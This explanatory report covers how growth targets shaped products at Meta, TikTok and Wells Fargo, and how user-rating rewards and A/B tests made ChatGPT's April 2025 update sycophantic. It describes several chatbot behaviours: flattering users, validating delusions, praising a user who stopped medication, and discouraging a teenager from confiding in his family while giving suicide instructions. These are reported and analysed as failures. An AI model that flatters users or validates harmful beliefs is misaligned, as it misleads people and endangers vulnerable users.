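On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises weak detection of fake accounts and poor tools for reporting scams, and lists advertiser verification among the possible remedies. Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. Meta can still contest them.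 The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, which on Meta's 2024 revenue would be $9.9 billion, about ten times the penalty its staff had anticipated.

### TikTok's sixty-minute limit

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18. Teenagers who reach the limit can keep watching by entering a passcode. In October 2024, thirteen states and Washington, D.C. sued the company over its effects on young people (Louisville Public Media, 2024). Kentucky's complaint quotes internal documents about the limit, including passages that TikTok had wanted to keep secret.

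OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that in the company's own test, a time-limit prompt reduced teenagers' use of TikTok by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107.

According to the complaint, TikTok had three measures of success for the tool. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage," and none was a reduction in screen time. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* also reports Kentucky's allegation that the company planned to "revisit the design" if the prompts reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%.

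This guardrail also protected time spent, and it left the tool little room to reduce it. If every teenager had stopped after an hour, the average would have been 60 minutes at most, a fall of at least 45%. Yet a fall of just 10%, to about 98 minutes, would have triggered a review. A review needn't have weakened the design, and the test never came close to the threshold, so the documents don't show TikTok withdrawing a limit that worked. Kentucky's complaint is that TikTok saw how little the prompt did and didn't try to improve it.

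TikTok could say that it wanted teenagers to make a deliberate choice, not necessarily to leave. One project manager did write that the "goal is not to reduce time spent", according to The Daily Star's *Leaked TikTok Court Docs Reveal Time Limit Tool Failed*, but another employee gave the objective as more daily active users and better retention. Alex Haurek, then TikTok's spokesman, said the complaint relied on misleading quotations and outdated documents taken out of context, and that the time limit was one of several safety features the company had introduced voluntarily.

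The documents about other apps offer less evidence. Bridgette Norring, whose son died after buying a counterfeit pill through Snapchat, submitted a selection of unsealed records to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2026. In one of them (Norring, 2026), Snap's staff describe the main purpose of Family Center, its parental controls, as having "a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and the press to". This closely resembles TikTok's first measure of success. Snap's staff also worried about engagement if teenagers disliked the feature, but there is no estimate of how much use Snap might have lost. In YouTube's documents, staff acknowledge that limiting autoplay at night "could result in sleep savings". This shows that they knew of a benefit, but not that anyone rejected the limit to protect viewing time. YouTube announced in 2021 that it would turn autoplay off by default for users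 aged 13 to 17.

### Wells Fargo's eight products

At the bank Wells Fargo, the growth target was the number of products (such as current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards) sold to each household. From the late 1990s, executives encouraged branches to aim for eight. This number was a proxy metric for how much of a customer's business the bank had won, and for years executives presented it to investors as a sign of strong customer relationships.

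Managers turned the goal into sales quotas for branches and individual staff. An investigation by the bank's independent directors, published in April 2017, found that some of its leaders called the sales plans "50/50" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Staff met their quotas partly by opening accounts without customers' permission, moving customers' money into those accounts to make them look active, and inventing PINs and email addresses to complete the paperwork.

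In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, reported that Wells Fargo staff might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for 565,000 credit cards without customers' consent. The bank paid $185 million to settle with the bureau, another federal regulator and the city and county of Los Angeles, without admitting wrongdoing. A wider review in 2017 raised the number of potentially unauthorised accounts to about 3.5 million. The review relied on patterns in account data, so it would have included some accounts that customers had wanted. But in 2020 Wells Fargo paid $3 billion to end federal criminal and civil investigations, and admitted that unrealistic goals had led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without consent.

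Wells Fargo earned little from the fake accounts. The bureau counted about $2 million in fees on the deposit accounts, while the bank's annual profits exceeded $20 billion. Meta, by contrast, earned substantial revenue from scam advertisers. Wells Fargo's sales figures no longer measured anything its owners wanted, and the bank was damaging the customer relationships that the sales target was supposed to build. This is much closer than Meta's case to the situation Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled, in which a bonus makes workers neglect something their employer needs.

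Wells Fargo abolished its product sales goals for branch staff on 1 October 2016. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred the company from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and controls. The cap stayed in place until June 2025.

### Who saw the harm and who could act

| | Meta's scam advertising | TikTok's time limit | Wells Fargo |
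|---|---|---|---|
| The number | A 0.15% limit on lost revenue | A review if teen use fell by more than 10% | Eight products per household |
| Who set it | Managers the documents don't name | Staff the reports don't name | Senior executives |
| Who saw the harm | Safety staff, and users who reported scams | Staff who ran the test | Branch staff, customers and internal investigators |
| Who could stop it | Senior executives | The company's product leaders | The head of the retail bank, the chief executive and the board |
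| What changed it | Taiwan's threatened fines; elsewhere, verification grew under public and regulatory pressure | No change after the test, Kentucky alleges | Press reports, a city's lawsuit and regulators' orders |

Company leaders differed in how much they knew. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees over sales practices in roughly five years, yet its directors learned the total only from the 2016 settlements, according to their own investigation. A board that sees only a few hundred dismissals at a time can believe the problem is limited to those employees. Meta's executives had the estimates when they chose a moderate plan, so better reporting alone would probably not have changed their decision.

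These three cases show that such trade-offs are not limited to Instagram or to software that ranks posts. The cases came to light through leaks and lawsuits, so they can't show how common the trade-offs are.

These cases also suggest why an ordinary fine may change little. A company can compare a one-off fine with income that recurs every six months, as Meta's staff did. Taiwan's fine grew with every offending advertisement, so Meta couldn't pay once and keep the income. The Federal Reserve's cap made Wells Fargo's growth depend on better controls. It is harder to say how much the cap improved the bank's conduct, since the bank had scrapped its sales goals 16 months before the cap began.

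## How have growth targets shaped AI chatbots?

A growth target can affect how a chatbot talks to people, whereas at a video app it affects which clips they see. Developers can put users' ratings into the reward signal that trains the model, and can train several candidate models and release the one that does best with users in an A/B test. OpenAI did both for an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, then withdrew it within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter people.

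### How ratings and tests reach the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its updates. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The weights on these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

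Suppose Maya asks Tern's chatbot whether she should leave her job to sell her paintings. A candid reply scores 0.8 on Tern's primary signal, which rewards accuracy and usefulness, and half of users would give it a thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores only 0.6, but 90% of users would give it a thumbs-up. If w is the weight on thumbs-up ratings, then

candid reply = 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering reply = 0.6 + 0.9w

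Training favours the candid reply when w is below 0.5 and the flattering one when it is above. A team might raise w from 0.4 to 0.6 for a good reason, such as the fact that a thumbs-down usually points to a real mistake. Tern's chatbot would then be sycophantic, tending to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, even though nobody had asked for that.

A thumbs-up is a proxy for user satisfaction rather than a growth target, and a company with no interest in growth might still collect it. Release decisions can be tied to growth more directly. If a company trains five versions of a chatbot and launches whichever brings the most people back the next day, any trait that brings people back has an advantage, even if nobody meant to train for it. The company can choose only among the versions it has trained, but it chooses again at every update. OpenAI made five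 major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in about a year.

A Wall Street Journal article excerpted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day to choose between two replies, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. People involved in the training said this was a large part of why users liked the model so much. Early versions trained heavily on users' preferences showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning.

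### The April 2025 update

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory and fresher data. They also added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also found that memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

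OpenAI's earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up ratings as something OpenAI already used in training, whereas the longer account calls the signal an addition. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025), a software developer, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time after collecting them for years. OpenAI's two accounts are compatible if the ratings had previously played some other part in training, but OpenAI hasn't said what that was.

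The fullest account of the launch decision is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). It reports that staff narrowed many candidate versions to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then A/B tested these with some users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then the return rate had become an important measure for Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and oversaw the update.

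OpenAI's account confirms that its A/B tests record ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", and that people who tried the new model seemed to like it. It doesn't mention how often users returned, so the claim that HH won partly on that measure depends on what the four employees said.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. A member of the team told the Times that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some testers felt the behaviour was "slightly" off but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. A specific warning about sycophancy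 would have given reviewers much more reason to wait than a report that something felt wrong.

None of the tests OpenAI ran before a release tracked sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Without such a test, the launch reviewers had to weigh favourable numbers against some colleagues' impressions. They went with the numbers, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". Who approved the launch isn't public.

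OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

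When Meta's reviewers considered private accounts, they had estimates of both the harm and the lost use. OpenAI's reviewers had no estimate of the harm, and they let a measured benefit outweigh a warning that nobody had quantified. Similarly, a manager in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gets whatever the bonus measures.

OpenAI promised that its launch reviews would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a release even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even small updates. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged outside verification.

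### The version that stayed

The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

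Altman and other executives had received an early warning in March, when people began emailing to describe extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

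The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. It sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family, and in its final messages it gave him practical instructions. He died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so any argument that ChatGPT contributed to his death has to concern earlier versions.

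Reporters found these cases by looking for them, so the total can't show how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures include people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, and they date from after OpenAI introduced a safer model.

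By the formula for rare events, detecting a 10% rise from 0.07% takes about 2.3 million users in each group. The whole test would include less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. An A/B test with "a small number" of users might have missed such a rise, but OpenAI could have run a larger one if it had been counting these conversations.

Before the April update, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't show that use caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may talk to it more. Later experiments have tried to settle whether it did.

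### A safer model, then Code Orange

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare the two models. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental-health problems and giving advice suited to the condition, but it couldn't pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The same MIT laboratory found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

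OpenAI updated the model again in October and estimated that replies falling short of its standards in mental-health conversations had become 65–80% less common. The outside comparisons are independent evidence of a real improvement, but they tested only the chatbot's replies, and nobody has published a measurement of how many crises the changes prevented.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. Heath reports in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* that so many users missed GPT-4o that OpenAI quickly brought it back as an option. In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose among personalities, and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for verified adults.

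That month Turley sent all employees a message declaring a "Code Orange". According to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so this meant adding at least 10 million in under three months.

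The memo set a 5% growth target with a deadline. As reported, it also linked a safety improvement to a commercial problem, which isn't the same as ordering anyone to reverse the improvement. OpenAI could have pursued the target with a faster app or better answers, and the published extracts don't show which changes it made or whether it succeeded. The full memo and the launch reviews that followed would show whether anyone weakened a safety setting to meet the target.

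In December, Altman declared a more urgent "code red" as Google's Gemini gained users. Gizmodo reports that he promised more speed, reliability and personalisation in a memo. TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges* reports that OpenAI paused its work on advertising and shopping agents to focus on the chatbot. According to the Wall Street Journal extracts, Altman also referred in the memo to the kind of user signals that had helped train GPT-4o. OpenAI had tests for sycophancy by then, so using such signals again need not produce the same result, but the pressure on training was much the same as before the April update.

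### Time spent, daily return and intent

OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it says it doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether users "leave the product having done what [they] came for". It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. In the same statement, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also acknowledged that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because people come back to a useful product.

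These statements are consistent with the Code Orange goal, because daily active users measure whether people return, not how long they stay. Meta drew a similar distinction when Instagram's staff testified that the company wanted more teenage sessions, not more time. Return is a better measure of usefulness than minutes, because someone who gets a good answer in two minutes and comes back the next day adds almost nothing to time spent. But a count of returning users includes both a student who comes back for help with algebra and a man who comes back because nobody but ChatGPT endorses his formula. HH did well on both return and users' ratings, so abandoning time spent as a target would not have stopped it.

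OpenAI has tracked hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use since early 2023, when, Turley says, some colleagues thought it strange to care about these measures. The company knew that sycophancy was a risk, and it launched HH after testers had expressed doubts. Some employees had worried about emotional dependence as early as 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

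The claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering to keep people talking is an inference from the results, though commentators sometimes present it as established. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* cites the Times for the claim that OpenAI optimised the chatbot specifically to boost interaction. But in the Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that the updates increased use and that the company destabilised some users "inadvertently". OpenAI also withdrew the most flattering version after three days, which counts against a deliberate plan, although public ridicule gave it another reason to act.

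This evidence supports a charge of negligence more strongly than one of deliberate manipulation. OpenAI had identified the risk but had no test for it, and preferred the results of a measure that couldn't detect it.

### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that its systems detected how serious his conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put continued engagement and session length ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

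Seven more suits followed in November. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The warnings that OpenAI and the Times describe are about HH, in April 2025, but GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, so the plaintiffs will need other documents to prove what the company knew then.

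In early 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 state cases be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. In April, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit about a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

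State governments have since sued OpenAI too, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI deceptively called harmful products safe. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to raise engagement and make them dependent. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to one set of allegations. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

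OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. In August it had introduced a version for teenagers with parental controls and extra safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's figures that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. If these figures are right, the typical teenager spends far less time on ChatGPT than on TikTok, where teenagers averaged about 108 minutes a day in TikTok's own test. But the complaints concern a small minority, and the average could be under 15 minutes even if a few teenagers talk to ChatGPT for hours.

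Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced three more private lawsuits in October, one over the suicide of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His family's complaint alleges that ChatGPT's design maximises engagement. No trial has yet tested that claim against OpenAI's internal records.

### Advertising, the end of GPT-4o, and agents

OpenAI's incentives changed in 2026. In January it announced a US test of advertisements in ChatGPT, and in February it began showing them to adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It promised that advertisers would not influence the chatbot's answers, and repeated that it doesn't optimise for time spent. Under a subscription, a longer conversation only uses more of OpenAI's computing power, but with advertisements it also gives the company more places to show them. This doesn't show that OpenAI has broken its promise not to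 optimise for time spent, but keeping that promise now means giving up possible advertising revenue, which it didn't in August 2025.

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back within days after users objected. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026, when far fewer users objected. OpenAI explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though at ChatGPT's size that could mean hundreds of thousands of people, some deeply attached to it. The second removal is weak evidence that the company now puts safety ahead of growth, because it put little of ChatGPT's usage at risk.

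Personal agents may make the old measures less informative. Bernard and Hendrix note that OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT, around 1 October 2026. If Maya's agent books her train while she sleeps, it helps her without her spending any time in the app. But if it also messages her every morning with a question that could have waited, it adds a daily active user in the same way as Tern's seventh-day notification. A company that judged its agents by daily use would have a reason to keep the morning message.

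### Companions at Character.AI and Meta

Character.AI's main product is conversation with invented characters, so long, emotional exchanges are its intended use, whereas ChatGPT became a companion for some people without OpenAI having set out to build one. In October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had killed himself after months of conversations with Character.AI's characters, sued the company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected, at that stage, the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The judge also let the family treat the app as a product, which would expose a chatbot's maker to the well-developed law on defective products (George Mason University slides, 2026). Character.AI and the family agreed to settle in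 January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app's design had caused Setzer's death.

Character.AI had by then gone further than OpenAI in limiting use by minors. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. It capped these chats at two hours a day, then ended them by 25 November. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, expected to lose some of these users. The company said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, based on self-reported ages. This is one of the few cases of a company openly accepting lower use to protect teenagers, although it acted only after several families had sued and members of Congress had proposed a ban.

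Minors also used Meta's chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, with rules for staff and contractors on what the chatbots could say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. The rules allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but prohibited them from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing such conversations after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

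The document is much better evidence of intent than a bad conversation would be, because people had considered the behaviour and written down that it was allowed, while a chatbot can produce a reply its makers never wanted. It is weaker evidence of a growth motive, for which Reuters relied on current and former employees who said the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them recalled Zuckerberg scolding managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complaining that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta declined to comment on those instructions. In January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

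## What do experiments show about optimising for engagement?

Internal memos show what a company's staff believed about engagement, but those beliefs may be wrong. Experiments can test them by randomly assigning some people a feed with a different ranking objective, or a chatbot trained with a different reward signal, and keeping everything else the same. Few published experiments do exactly this. Many switch people to a chronological feed, which also changes whose posts they see. Others pay people to leave an app, which tests the effect of the app as a whole.

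Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people typically differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.2 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

### What Twitter's ranking chose

In early 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the result with what users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 US users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking had chosen for each person and the ten newest from accounts that person followed. Each participant then judged all the tweets in random order.

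Tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking expressed more anger than the newest tweets (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD). Reading them made participants feel worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but wanted the ranked political tweets less (0.18 SD). Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it. Reviewers who looked only at time spent would have approved the ranking without learning that it selected political tweets people wanted less.

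Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's tweets by stated preference. The new order contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents. Attacks on those opponents were about as common as before. Asking users what they want could therefore make feeds calmer but more one-sided. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to re-sort, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. The audit also covers a single moment, so it can't show whether anyone's feelings lasted.

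A later study suggests why the ranking gets users' preferences wrong. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 US users about their basic values, such as caring or tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts (−0.15).

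Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well. Replies matched them less well, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that conflicted with their values. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so people who argue with posts they dislike may be causing the algorithm to show them more of those posts. Facebook's scoring of comments at 30 points had the same weakness. However, this part of the study relies on 149 participants, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the mechanism causally. In a second sample, the algorithm was slightly aligned with Republicans' values and still misaligned with Democrats'.

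X controlled the algorithm in both studies, but on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, researchers could write the ranking objective themselves. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned participants to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a feed designed to diversify what people saw. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content, and left people less able to judge the norms of their own network. After the election, its users saw 57.3% more political posts than users of the chronological feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*. Users of the diversified feed saw less contentious material and still had a positive experience. This is the most direct evidence that the objective itself changes what people see, because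 the researchers knew what each feed was maximising.

### The chronological-feed trial of 2020

It is harder to show that a different feed changes the people who read it. The largest attempt took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied about 23,000 consenting users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and moved a random group on each app to a chronological feed for three months.

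People on the chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the apps. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both apps, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The change had no significant effect on political knowledge or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The estimated effect on polarisation was below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way.

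Meta's involvement made some people suspicious of this result. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* explains that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, it could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text.

A more specific objection is that Meta changed the ordinary feed during the trial. From early November 2020 it introduced 63 emergency "break glass" changes to make untrustworthy news less visible, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works. The critics estimate that these changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, Courthouse News reports. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December, so for more than half of it the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with a temporarily safer algorithm.

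The critics are right that the emergency changes limit the finding about untrustworthy news, since Facebook's usual algorithm might have compared less favourably. The changes matter less for the finding about polarisation, because the surveys measured attitudes, on average, about six weeks into the trial and only days after the changes began. Most of the exposure before then was to the usual algorithm.

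Switching the algorithm off may also have done so little because people were already used to it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, regardless of which they had used before. Among those who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their policy priorities in a conservative direction by 0.11 SD. Switching it off had no comparable effect on those who started on the algorithmic feed.

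The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after it was switched off. A trial that only removes an algorithm can therefore miss effects it has already had. Even so, switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarisation or well-being. The result for switching it on comes from only 1,206 people, all of whom had chosen a chronological feed over the algorithmic default.

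### Moving hostile posts down the feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a more targeted experiment, which left the X feed in place and used a browser extension to move particular posts. A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as support for political violence or distrust of opponents, and the extension moved any post with at least four of them. The trial had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, and the extension changed the feed for the last seven.

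People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error were wide, and the true warming could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People who saw fewer of the posts were also about 5 points less angry out of 100 while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the survey after the trial.

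The preprint reported no significant change in engagement, but the version published in *Science* in November 2025 is less reassuring for a company with a growth target. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog reports that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. A launch reviewer could therefore see an improvement or a loss, depending on whether they measured likes per post or time spent.

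*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes work over longer periods and on more than one platform. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, a second did the same and demoted insults and outrage, and a third added news from credible sources. The remaining two promoted political posts that challenged stereotypes or that both parties' supporters would value.

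Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being didn't change. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted these rankings, which seems plausible, though the trial couldn't test it. They expect this because the extension worked only on desktop computers and gave creators no reason to change what they posted.

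An effect of 0.027 SD lies within the margin of error of the 2020 trial, so both results are consistent with ranking having a small effect on polarisation over a few months. Neither shows how far years of engagement ranking have changed politics, because the comparison groups have lived through those years too.

### Time people would rather not spend

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested whether people use the apps more than they want to, which these other trials do not show. Their experiment included about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. For three weeks, they paid people in one group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of social media, web browsers and YouTube. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that people had been acting partly out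 of habit.

Another group received an app that let them set daily limits for themselves. They used it and cut their screen time by 22 minutes a day without being paid to. People who were happy with their use would have had no reason to restrict it. From both results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If Maya were typical, she would rather have spent about 19 of her 60 minutes on Tern differently.

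The 31% figure comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on the model's assumptions, and the study overlapped with the first months of the pandemic. The experiment supports Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between the impulsive and the considered self. But it changed people's incentives and tools, not the apps, so it can't show how many of the unwanted minutes result from the ranking objective and how many, perhaps even 19 minutes, people would also waste on a chronological feed.

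### What recommendation is worth

Engagement ranking also helps people find things they like. Netflix has about 7,000 films and series in the United States, far more than anyone could look through. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used the viewing records of two million subscribers to estimate what would happen if the company simplified its system:

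| Replacement for Netflix's recommendations | Estimated fall in engagement |
|---|---|
| The kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier | 4% |
| The most popular titles for everybody | 12% |
| Titles chosen at random | 16% |

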